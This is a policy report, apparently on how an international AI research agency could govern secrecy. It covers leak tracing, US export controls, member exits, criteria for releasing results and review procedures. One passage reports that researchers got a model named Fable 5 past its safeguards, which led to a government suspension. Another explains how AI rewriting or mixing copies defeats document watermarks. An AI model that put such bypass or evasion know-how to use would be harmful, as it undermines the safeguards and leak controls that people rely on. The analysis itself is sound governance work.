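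The agency can mark each government's copy of a document by varying the wording. If an author writes 20 phrases in two equally good versions, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, so each reader can have a unique one. When a copy leaks, the agency compares the wording to identify whose it was. The method fails if someone has an AI system rewrite the text, or if two members compare their copies and mix the wording, which would be easy because two random copies differ in about ten places.

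The agency could mark a model by training it to give a particular odd answer to a nonsense question. If a member's national model later gave the same answer, the member would probably have trained that model on the agency's outputs.

A stolen method is much harder to trace. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a member is cheating. Six months later the agency's secret technique turns up in that member's national model. This would happen 90% of the time if the member had cheated, and 30% of the time if it had not, because other people keep having the same ideas. The chance that it cheated is then

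(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

A suspicious change of direction at a member's national laboratory is a reason to investigate the member, but not to expel it. Access records would help more, since they would show whether the member's staff had opened the relevant files just before the change. The members could also agree to let an inspector read the laboratory's notes after such a change. Few will like the idea, but the others could take a member's refusal into account.

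Intelligence services will sometimes catch a member spying. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence found four Russian officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into wireless networks, in a car parked beside the headquarters of the OPCW, of which Russia is a member. The Dutch stopped them, but a host country's service could not be relied on if the host were the one stealing. At least two members' services should therefore watch the site, and the treaty should oblige every member to report a suspected breach within days, so that no member waits four years to be told, as Britain and West Germany did over Khan.

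### When national law overrides the treaty

An American law can override an agreement to share secrets, as happened to Britain after the Second World War. In 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in Quebec to work on the atomic bomb together. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members didn't know about the agreement, passed the McMahon Act, which stopped nearly all sharing of atomic information with other countries. Full cooperation on weapons didn't resume until 1958. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. The partner then doesn't get the information, although the United States may be in breach of international law.

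Later agreements defer to national law from the start. A NATO agreement on atomic information, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2020), allows the United States to add to the list of what it shares only if its Atomic Energy Act permits the transfer. The agreement also excludes all information on naval nuclear propulsion. The American members of an AI agency would probably want a similar clause.

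In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act without a new law. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

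Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered foreign employees of other American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were available again on 1 July.

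The two sides disagree about whether the danger was real. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the method could produce a working cyber weapon and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. It also trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time.

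The legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that a user who only reads the model's answers has received an export, because they never see the weights or the code. SC Magazine UK reported that Legion, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. But even a weak order can be effective for 18 days, because the company has to comply during the legal dispute.

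A similar letter to an American-based agency could lock out half its researchers on a Friday evening. The treaty should therefore require a member to show its evidence to the others, and to give notice before it restricts access. Every government will insist on an exception for emergencies, but the treaty can limit emergency restrictions to perhaps 72 hours unless a majority of members agrees to extend them. An American president could ignore that limit, but doing so would be a clear breach of the treaty rather than a dispute about export regulations. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create a security review agency with proportionate emergency powers, and eventually mutual recognition with allies. That would also help a multinational research agency, because its members would know in advance which American officials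 could stop its work and on what grounds.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on early access to new models. It describes a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

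In practice, companies have had little choice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. If the agency joined such a scheme and the other member governments counted as trusted partners, Washington could have each new model up to a month before they did. The treaty should give all members access on the same day.

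### Licences for colleagues in the same building

American export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, the law treats this as an export, called a "deemed export", to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Foreigners with permanent residence in the US are exempt. An American engineer who explained a controlled chip design to a Dutch colleague in the United States would be exporting it to the Netherlands, and might need a licence first.

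Most AI know-how doesn't currently need such a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list, but the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally cancelled the rule in November. However, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on an organisation immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic.

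The weights would be the easiest thing to control in this way. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would shut out the developer's own foreign staff but wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights. The excluded staff might include the researchers best able to fix whatever had worried the government. In a joint laboratory, foreign staff could be most of the people who work on the model.

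The agency's own secrecy rules would make this worse. Under American export regulations, fundamental research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and haven't accepted restrictions for security or commercial reasons. A university team that plans to publish can therefore include foreign researchers without a licence. Once the agency decides to limit some results to members or withhold them, that work loses the exemption, and sharing any controlled technology in it requires a licence for each foreign colleague.

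Moving to another country wouldn't completely solve the problem, because American technology remains subject to American rules abroad, and showing it to a citizen of a third country can count as a re-export. Under separate hardware rules, sending advanced chips to countries including Singapore and Brazil has required a licence since November, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US. Singapore signed the September call for control of frontier models and would be a natural candidate for membership.

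The members should issue general licences before anyone starts work, each covering all cleared staff of the agency and all the technology in its programme. The United States set a precedent in 2024 when it exempted Britain and Australia from licences for most defence trade, as part of the AUKUS security partnership, though it kept a list of excluded technologies. The agency's members would probably insist on a list too. They should keep it short and agree on it in advance, so that researchers don't find out after joining that they can't read their own team's code.

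### Secrecy orders for private research

Outsiders will sometimes rediscover what the agency has withheld, and member governments may want to stop them from publishing, which is very difficult in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a government order against publishing private AI research would be a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens). American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. To get one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, and an appeal to national security isn't enough by itself.

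The standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the New York Times from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The documents were classified, but this didn't help the government because the newspaper had not promised to keep them secret. In 1979 the government briefly won an order against a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, however large. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. The government would have stronger evidence to show a judge now that AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems, but these break-ins are far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb.

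Weights probably have less protection than ideas. In a case about encryption software called Snuffle, a federal appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think training algorithms are protected because engineers write and discuss them, while weights are closer to machine code. A court could therefore uphold a licensing system for releasing models if the system had clear standards, quick decisions, and a right to go before a judge, and if the government had to justify any refusal. An order to suppress a paper on how to train the model would be much harder to defend.

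The agency can restrict its own staff more tightly than outside researchers, since staff agree to the restrictions when they take the job. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld a CIA contract that required a former officer, Frank Snepp, to submit his writing for review, and it ordered him to give up his profits from a book he had published without doing so. But a treaty can't give the American government power over outside researchers that the Constitution denies it, under a principle the court set out in 1957. The members should therefore promise to protect information that originates in the agency, but only to ask outsiders to withhold their findings, because the US could not carry out a treaty that required every member to suppress independent discoveries.

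### When a member leaves

A member may leave NATO's security agreement with a year's notice, but it remains bound by its existing obligations. The agency should adopt the same rule. Two recent departures show what else the agency's members would have to settle.

Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and British companies built important parts of it. Galileo includes an encrypted signal for governments that is harder to jam or fake than the public one. After the Brexit vote, the EU said Britain would become an outside country under the signal's rules, which Britain had helped to make. Britain might negotiate permission to use the signal, but its companies could no longer do the most sensitive development work. The EU also moved a backup security centre from southern England to Spain. In November 2018, Britain decided that its armed forces would not rely on the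 signal. It spent two years studying a system of its own before cancelling the plan.

The EU's position on Britain's access to the Galileo satellite navigation system was harsh but consistent. If Britain had kept its access after leaving the EU, the secure signal would have been open to a country that no longer answered to the EU's courts. But Britain had paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo, by its government's estimate, and didn't get it back. An AI agency could reduce resentment over a member's departure by agreeing on the terms for leaving at the start, including what happens to the departing member's share of the chips.

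The US removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 because Turkey had bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The US feared that Russia could use the system's radar to learn how to detect the F-35. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July, and the White House announced the removal five days later. Turkish pilots training in the US had to go home. Turkey had been a partner since 2002, and its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. Ellen Lord, who ran the Pentagon's purchasing, put the cost of finding new suppliers at $500–600 million, and Turkish factories went on supplying some parts for years because they took so long to replace. Turkey called the decision unfair, and the remaining partners eventually signed a new memorandum without it.

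The US could withhold aircraft it hadn't delivered. An AI agency can close accounts and stop sending results, but it can't recover a training method from 30 researchers who have gone home. A member that plans to leave also has good reason to collect what it can during its year of notice. The agency should therefore cut off access to new secrets on the day the member gives notice, and let that member's researchers apply to stay under another member's sponsorship. It should also avoid depending on one member for hardware that nobody else can make, which will be difficult with Dutch chipmaking machines and American chips.

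When a member leaves, the agency would also have to replace the key that encrypts the weights. If any six of the nine members can together decrypt the weights, a departing member still holds one of the nine key shares and could decrypt an old backup with the help of five others. The remaining eight should create a new key, re-encrypt every stored copy and destroy the old copies. They should do this before the departing member's engineers hand in their passes, and check that none of those engineers has kept a copy encrypted under the old key.

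## Criteria for publishing, sharing or withholding a result

The treaty would settle who may receive a members-only result, but the agency also needs a way to decide which results should be members-only. The American government has been making similar decisions about scientific information since 1945, and most of its criteria are public. They work best for weapons and are harder to apply to AI, because the same AI result can be ordinary science, a safety improvement and useful to a rival.

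### What the Manhattan Project released

The US government first wrote release criteria for atomic research so that it could publish a book. In 1945 the physicist Henry Smyth prepared a public history of the bomb project. He and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to General Groves, drew up the rules for what could go in. According to Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, each item had to pass three tests:

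- It helped readers understand the project, or was useful to American scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it once they knew the project had worked.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a small group could discover it within a year.

The small group meant 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, in a well-equipped college laboratory. This is still one of the few exact definitions of "easy to work out" in any secrecy rule. An AI agency would have to update it, because what a group can discover now also depends on its chips and AI agents. The agency might ask whether 15 researchers could find the result in three months with a fixed amount of computing power and the best AI agents on the market.

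In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general policy on releasing information. Tolman's committee, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, listed eight reasons to release information and three to keep it secret. Six of the reasons for release were about advancing science or technology. The other two were that outsiders already knew most of the information, or could easily get it by theory or a minor experiment. The reasons for secrecy were damage to military security, to America's position in international talks, and to its patents.

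The committee then sorted the project's topics into three groups. It wanted to release one group immediately and keep another secret, but accounts of the middle group differ. Quist describes it as possibilities for release. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US Energy Department, describes it as information whose release would help national welfare and long-term security. The agency should decide whether "members-only" means that a result might be released or that it should eventually be released, because otherwise results in that category will stay there.

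Tolman's committee thought close control of much scientific information made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would badly weaken the United States in perhaps twenty. The senior reviewers who applied the policy went further, telling Groves in August 1946 that nobody could keep facts of nature secret for long and that trying to do so even for a year or two was bad for the country. In 1947 reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of about 1,200 documents. That rate is high, but laboratories presumably submitted the documents they expected to pass.

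The committee's list has no legal force today. In 1946 Congress set a stricter standard, which let the Atomic Energy Commission release information only if publishing it would not adversely affect the common defence. The commission's second director of classification found it hard to ever reach that conclusion, since almost any technical fact might help an enemy a little. An AI agency that made its scientists prove a result harmless would have the same trouble.

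### The American rules in force today

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), governs most American secrets. It sets three levels according to the damage that officials expect from a leak: Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage, Secret for serious damage, and Confidential for lesser damage. The order still defines the rules, according to an August post by the head of ISOO, the office that oversees American classification (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026).

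The order reverses the burden of proof that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. To classify something, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosing it could cause. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, the official must leave it unclassified, and if there is doubt about the level, the lower one applies. Nobody may use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Basic research stays unclassified unless it clearly relates to national security.

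Every secret also needs an end date. If the official can't name an earlier date, secrecy normally lasts ten years, and the official can extend it to 25. Even ten years is far too long for most AI research. Ten years ago, nobody had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Parts of the order would work badly for a multinational agency. Under it, officials presume that leaking a foreign government's information causes damage. If each member treated the agency's results as foreign information, secrecy would become every member's default. A leak also doesn't automatically end an item's classification, so the agency's scientists could be forbidden to discuss something their competitors had already read. The rule on compilations is worth copying, though. It lets officials classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals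 alone. Ten papers on choosing training data, for example, might each be harmless but together amount to instructions for doing it.

The nuclear rules are more specific. They are in part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the relevant chapter, eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, was current on 6 August 2026. RD stands for Restricted Data, the main category of American nuclear secrets. Before creating a new secret, the Energy Department's director of classification considers seven questions:

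- Do knowledgeable people know it so widely that secrecy would look foolish?
- Would publication put American weapons at risk?
- Would it significantly help another country towards nuclear weapons?
- Would it help terrorists?
- Would it harm foreign relations?
- Would it benefit public debate, education or the economy?
- Would it make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable to the public?

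Like the executive order, the regulation rules out classification when there is significant doubt. But it doesn't order or weight the seven questions, so two careful directors could give the same answers and still disagree about what to do.

The list of presumptions in eCFR is more useful in practice. Officials start by assuming that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret, but that general descriptions of the same production processes are not. They also presume that the fact that a weapon has safety features, such as fire-resistant parts, is open, along with anything that concerns only public health and safety or the environment. An AI agency could write a similar list but couldn't copy this one, because it includes mathematics and engineering among the basic sciences presumed open, and a new training method consists almost entirely of those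 two.

President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers fundamental research that the government funds at universities and laboratories. The results are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it should decide this before awarding the money. Unclassified research can be restricted only by statute. The directive followed a 1982 study which found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open science had contributed little of it.

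There is good evidence that NSDD-189 is still in force, but most of it dates from 2024 and 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) concluded in May 2025 that the directive's principles largely governed federal research. It also cited a 2024 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which found the principles still valid. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) is consistent with these findings, because its research security measures mostly concern who receives funding and whom they work with, rather than what they publish. But a proposed rule on federal grants could weaken the policy. The Association of American Universities objected in July that the rule would restrict how researchers communicate their findings (AAU 2026).

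The directive would be difficult to apply to AI. It defines fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. The leading AI companies used to publish most of their methods and now keep many of them secret, so what counts as "ordinary" depends on the policy the agency is trying to set. The directive's choice between classified and open would also not allow for unclassified results shared only among members. The agency can still adopt its good idea of telling researchers before they start whether they will probably be able to publish.

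### Criteria written for AI

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined what could go wrong when rival states do safety research together. The work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They divided the first risk into two, since a technique might improve the best models everywhere or mainly help a rival catch up. A laboratory that wants to stay ahead would worry about helping a rival catch up, while one that thinks AI is moving too fast, like MAGIC, would worry about both.

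They applied these risks to four areas of research:

- Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power someone used to train it. Confirming a claim rarely makes a model better. Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could build in a way to fake compliance, so the researchers suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws.
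- Protocols are shared procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly write down what everyone already knows, so the technical risks are small, though governments may try to bend a standard to suit their own companies.
- Infrastructure includes computing clusters and research software. It is riskier, because people can use the same chips and tools to build stronger models.
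- Evaluations test what a model can do. Testers look for ways to get the best performance out of it, and those tricks can be useful to developers. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models.

Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation to be easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't rule out the harder two. Among evaluations, for instance, a test for biased answers reveals much less than a test for hacking ability.

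These ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and they don't count the benefits of cooperation. They also cover joint work, not the publication of finished results. Someone who reads a paper can't tamper with the agency's servers, which removes much of the opportunity for harm, but publication reaches criminals and terrorists as well as governments. The ratings are therefore a better guide to what members can share with each other than to what the agency can publish.

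The Centre for Future Generations proposes sorting whole research programmes instead of individual results, with programmes under different security requirements running side by side. Its tiers apply to member countries, so that the agency could admit more of them later and still protect sensitive technology. If each programme set its requirements at the start, researchers would know the rules when they joined, which is fairer than finding out after two years that they can't publish. But research is unpredictable, and someone trying to make a model more reliable in a lightly restricted programme could discover how to make it much better at hacking. The programme's requirements should therefore set the default for how each result is handled, but the agency should still check the result.

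Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more. That depends on whether attackers would have learned the information anyway and can use it, and on whether defenders can find and distribute a fix. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can write a patch and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same for AI research. A better way to imitate a person's voice, for example, can exploit people's trust, which a software patch can't fix.

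### An ordered set of tests

The following sequence combines the criteria above. No government or laboratory uses it, so an agency should test it on past cases before relying on it.

1. Is the result already public, or easy to derive? If so, publish it, unless the agency's version adds something new.
2. Would it help someone cause mass harm? If so, start from withheld.
3. If it wouldn't cause mass harm, would it speed up rivals? If so, start from members-only, with an end date. If not, publish it.
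4. Can defenders act first? If so, tell them now and publish when they have had time to act.
5. Can the agency separate the finding from the method? If so, release the finding more widely than the method.
6. Would silence hide a danger from people exposed to it? If so, warn them now, with enough detail to protect themselves and no more.

The first three tests set the initial decision, and the last three can make it less restrictive. A result that would help cause mass harm stays withheld if no defence is available and the agency cannot safely separate any finding from it. The agency must still warn anyone the result puts in danger.

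A result should count as "easy to derive" only if the people who might misuse it could easily derive it. Fifteen good biologists could probably work out many things that a terrorist group couldn't, so when judging results about weapons, the agency should imagine a much weaker team than Smyth's. It should also be careful about confirming rumours. Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, since it showed everyone that a bomb was possible. The bombing of Nagasaki then showed that plutonium worked. Similarly, if a hundred ideas for improving AI are already public, officially confirming that one of them works reveals new information.

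Mass harm comes before rivalry because it is harder to reverse. A rival that gets a training method a year early may lose its lead later, but nobody can undo an epidemic. So the American rule of releasing a result when in doubt is sensible for rivalry, but if the concern is mass harm, the agency should withhold a doubtful result for a short fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while it gets more evidence. In both cases, whoever wants a result kept secret should have to write down who could use it and what it would let them do that they couldn't do before, not just that it might be dangerous.

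The members will argue most about which countries count as rivals. A laboratory of close allies could easily list them, but a joint US-China laboratory would have to leave out the US and China, which most people would put at the top. Members will also be tempted to protect their own companies. The American order forbids classifying information to restrain competition, but several of the proposed agencies exist partly to give members an economic advantage. The treaty should at least say that protecting members' companies can delay publication only for a limited time and never justifies withholding a result altogether.

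Whether defenders can act before attackers depends partly on how quickly a fix spreads. Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, and each month half of those still unpatched get the fix. Attackers would have a million targets if the agency published the details on the day the patch came out, but 125,000 if it waited three months. The agency can't wait until every computer is patched, because some owners never install updates, and attackers may work out the flaw from the patch in the meantime. For a dangerous biological finding, the equivalent of a patch might be a vaccine that takes years, or there might not be one.

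Separating a finding from its method has worked before. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI findings can often be separated from their methods too. The agency could tell hospitals that models can now break into a certain type of network without sharing the prompts and tools used to do it.

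The last test protects people outside the membership. A Brazilian power company has no seat on the agency's board, but it may run the same vulnerable software as a German one. The agency could warn the company to disconnect a particular component without explaining how to attack it. Sometimes even that warning would show attackers where to look, and the agency then has to compare how quickly attackers could exploit it with how quickly operators could act on it. The agency should not be able to skip this comparison on the grounds that non-members are not its responsibility.

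### Five kinds of result

The table shows where the tests usually lead.

| Kind of result | Tests that matter most | Usual outcome | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Speeding up rivals; hidden danger | Open | A large gain in capabilities that the agency can't separate |
| Evaluation findings | Mass harm; separating the finding | Summary to members and a warning to those exposed; dangerous details withheld | Harmless subjects, such as biased answers, can be open |
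| Efficiency gains | Easy to derive; speeding up rivals | Members-only for some months, then open | A saving so large that small groups could build dangerous models |
| Software vulnerabilities | Defenders acting first | Withheld except from the software's maker, then open after patching | No maker left to fix it, or attacks already under way |
| Weights | Mass harm; defenders acting first | Withheld for the most capable models | A model no more dangerous than those already public |

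Vulnerabilities are the one case where members should usually wait. Telling nine governments about an unpatched flaw would help their hackers as well as their defenders. The agency should tell the maker first and give members instructions for protecting their systems. It should act quickly. RAND found that an average of 6.9 years passed before somebody else disclosed a flaw, but people did nearly all the searching then, and models now find flaws too.

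The agency has few options for releasing a model's weights because it can't publish the useful parts of the model and withhold the dangerous ones. It could instead let people use the model without giving them the weights, or publish a smaller model that lacks the dangerous abilities. Some of these choices have been tested in practice, with biology experiments on the H5N1 flu virus and with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview.

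### How long to withhold an efficiency gain

Suppose the agency finds a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. The method doesn't directly help anyone cause mass harm, but rivals would be eager to have it. Under the tests, the agency should share it only with members until a set date, so it has to choose that date.

A natural starting point is how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same saving. If a method lets developers use k times less computing power, and efficiency improves g-fold each year, the head start in months is

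12 × log k ÷ log g.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, and colleagues, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a method that halves training compute equalled about eight months of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also by Ho and colleagues, put the reduction at about sixfold a year, which makes the same method equal to about 4.6 months of progress (12 × log 2 ÷ log 6).

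| Cut in training compute | Head start if efficiency doubles every eight months | Head start at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 8 months | 4.6 months |
| 90% | 27 months | 15 months |

A 10% saving is hardly worth classifying, because much of the three weeks would pass while a committee met and staff stored their notes properly. But if a 90% saving cut the cost of training a dangerous model from $100 million to $10 million, many more groups could afford one, and the agency would have to go back to the mass-harm test.

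The head start is only a rough guide to how long the secret will stay valuable. After 4.6 months, rivals may have found other methods that make this one redundant, and the agency would lose nothing by publishing it. But if the method works alongside their new ones, it would still halve their computing bill and be worth hiding. Most methods probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The agency could withhold the method in the example for five months after discovery, then extend that period only if someone shows that the method still improves the best current recipe.

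Other people will also be looking for the method. Suppose three rivals each have a 10% chance per month of finding it independently, and any of them would publish it. The chance that it stays secret through any one month is 0.9³, or about 73%. This falls to about 21% over five months and 8% over eight. If a month counts as exclusive when the method is still secret at its start, a five-month rule gives the agency about 2.9 months of exclusive use on average, and an eight-month rule gives it about 3.4.

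The extra three months of secrecy therefore add about two weeks of advantage, while researchers outside the membership who could have checked or improved the method go without it. The 10% figure is invented, but whenever rediscovery is likely, the later months of a secret are worth much less than the early ones. The agency should also end the restriction as soon as someone else publishes the method, instead of waiting for the set date.

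The 4.6 months have to be counted from the day the researchers find the method. If they take three months to write it up, only 1.6 months remain, and a two-month review would use up the rest. It would be simpler to restrict efficiency gains above a certain size to members automatically from the day of discovery, and release them on the end date unless somebody objects. Using the method could reveal its existence sooner. If the agency starts selling access to a model at half the usual price, its rivals will guess that it has found something, much as physicists did after Hiroshima.

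### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Some results improve both safety and efficiency. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. It helped make language models less likely to produce harmful answers and also made them much more useful. An agency that had invented it in secret would have had good reasons both to publish it and to withhold it.

Withholding such a method is riskier than withholding an ordinary efficiency gain, because an accident with a rival's model could hurt the members too. If a rival is going to build a powerful model anyway, the members would prefer it to be safe. But if the method is published, the rival may use the performance gain to build the model sooner, or use the method to make the model obey orders the members would strongly oppose.

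The agency should first try to separate a result's effect on safety from its effect on performance. It could publish a test that detects deceptive behaviour without publishing the training recipe that removed it, or release a simpler version of the method that keeps most of the safety benefit but less of the performance gain. Separating the two is harder than it was with permissive action links, which were devices added to a weapon. A safety method that changes how a model learns may be impossible to explain without explaining how to train a better model.

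If the effects can't be separated, the agency can make a rough comparison. Suppose publication would bring a rival's model forward by s years and remove a fraction c of its risk of a serious accident. The early model adds s years of exposure to risk, but every year of operation is safer. If the yearly risk is otherwise constant, the total risk with publication falls below the total without it after

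s ÷ c years.

For a speed-up of three months (0.25 years) and a 25% cut in risk, the break-even point is 0.25 ÷ 0.25, or one year after the early model arrives. If the method removes only 10% of the risk, it comes after two and a half years. Nobody knows the size of the original risk, but it cancels out of the calculation.

The calculation leaves out military advantage and deliberate misuse, and it assumes that the safety method keeps working as models improve, which is doubtful over two and a half years. It is still a decent argument for publishing methods that improve safety a lot and speed up AI development only a little, and for being much more hesitant about methods that do the reverse. It also shows why researchers should measure both effects before they ask for a decision. Without those measurements, someone could label a capability gain as safety research to get it published, or label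 an embarrassing safety result as a capability gain to keep it hidden.

The case for sharing a method also depends on whether the rival would use the safety part. A developer in a hurry might keep the better performance and skip the checks that made the method safe. The agency could offer the method privately in exchange for proof that the rival is using it properly. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the two easiest areas for rivals to work on together, so the members could work with the rival on a way to verify its use of the method before handing it over.

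## The review procedure, from project proposal to declassification

A review procedure must ensure that someone applies the tests, on time, to everything that might leave the agency. It should start before the research does. The United States built such a procedure for atomic research after the Second World War and ran part of it jointly with Britain and Canada, so the agency wouldn't have to invent most of the stages.

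### The stages in order

When researchers propose a project, the agency should give it a provisional outcome (open, members-only or withheld). In January 1952 the US Atomic Energy Commission began sorting outside research contracts in a similar way. Quist describes its four categories, which would carry over to AI quite well:

- Clearly open work, with essentially no chance of producing secrets. For an AI agency, this might be a study of biased answers.
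- Work that starts open but might produce secrets, such as research on how models reason.
- Work outside the open fields whose results reviewers can still release, such as most methods for cheaper training.
- Closed work that will probably produce nothing publishable, such as tests of whether a model can design a pathogen.

The agency should reassess a project when an evaluation shows that a model can do something new and dangerous. Suppose a team is teaching a model to find mistakes in its own code, and the project's provisional outcome is "open". If a test then shows that the model can break into a hospital network, the team should release nothing until reviewers have reassessed the project. The agency should set the test scores that trigger a reassessment in advance, because a team that is about to publish will find reasons why a surprising score doesn't count. Reviewers should also be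 able to loosen the restrictions on a project if an ability they feared never appears.

Reviewers should check the actual talk, paper or code before it leaves the agency. In the American system of 1946, a laboratory's director read each document first and then sent it to a reviewer who knew the subject. If the two disagreed, a senior reviewer decided. The Army at first refused to publish anything that the written guide didn't expressly list as releasable. Project scientists objected that the guide was meant to give broad guidance, and the Army soon gave way. An AI agency should also treat its guide as broad guidance, because no guide can list findings that nobody has made yet.

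Talks are the hardest to review. Reviewers can read the slides in advance but can't know what the audience will ask, so the speaker needs a short list of subjects to decline. The speaker's job can also give something away. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who served as a senior reviewer, explained in *Physics Today* in 1950 that interest in a fact may look like idle curiosity until readers learn which laboratory was interested.

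Reviewers should give written reasons for each decision, including what would change their minds. This makes it harder to keep something secret from a bad motive, but only if somebody else reads the reasons. A government committee reported in 1995 that Atomic Energy Commission officials had continued to classify documents about wartime radiation experiments on people in 1947 and 1948, partly because of possible lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment".

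An author who disagrees, or a member that thinks a release is dangerous, should be able to appeal to senior reviewers who took no part in the first decision. The reviewers should answer to neither the security office nor the press office. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission took declassification away from the office that promoted publication, partly because it saw a possible conflict of interest.

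Finally, every restriction should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Renewal should require a new written reason and approval from someone more senior than the last person who signed. When a restriction expires, the material should be released automatically, because if officials have to act first, they can keep it secret by doing nothing. History News Network describes how the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies resisted the declassification rules in an earlier executive order, partly by delaying.

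According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999), news that a piece of atomic information was no longer secret usually went only to the classification officers who needed it. To inform the public as well, the agency should post the full paper in a public repository on the day its restriction ends.

### What a missed deadline should mean

When a reviewer misses a deadline, the agency should release the paper if the only worry is rivals and withhold it if the worry is mass harm, as it should with any other doubt about a result. If the agency withheld every overdue paper, a reviewer could suppress one simply by not responding. Automatic release, however, could make instructions for a weapon public because a reviewer was overworked. Overdue mass-harm cases should go automatically to more senior people, and the agency should publish the number of these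 cases.

The time limits below are suggestions.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project proposal | Programme head and a reviewer from another programme | 1 week | The project starts as members-only |
| New capability | Technical panel | 10 days | Nothing leaves, and senior reviewers take the case |
| Talk, paper or code | Two reviewers | 2 weeks | Released, unless someone has raised mass harm |
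| Appeal | Three senior reviewers | 2 weeks | The author wins, unless the issue is mass harm |
| Expiry | Whoever wants to renew must apply | 1 month before the date | Released, unless the issue is mass harm |

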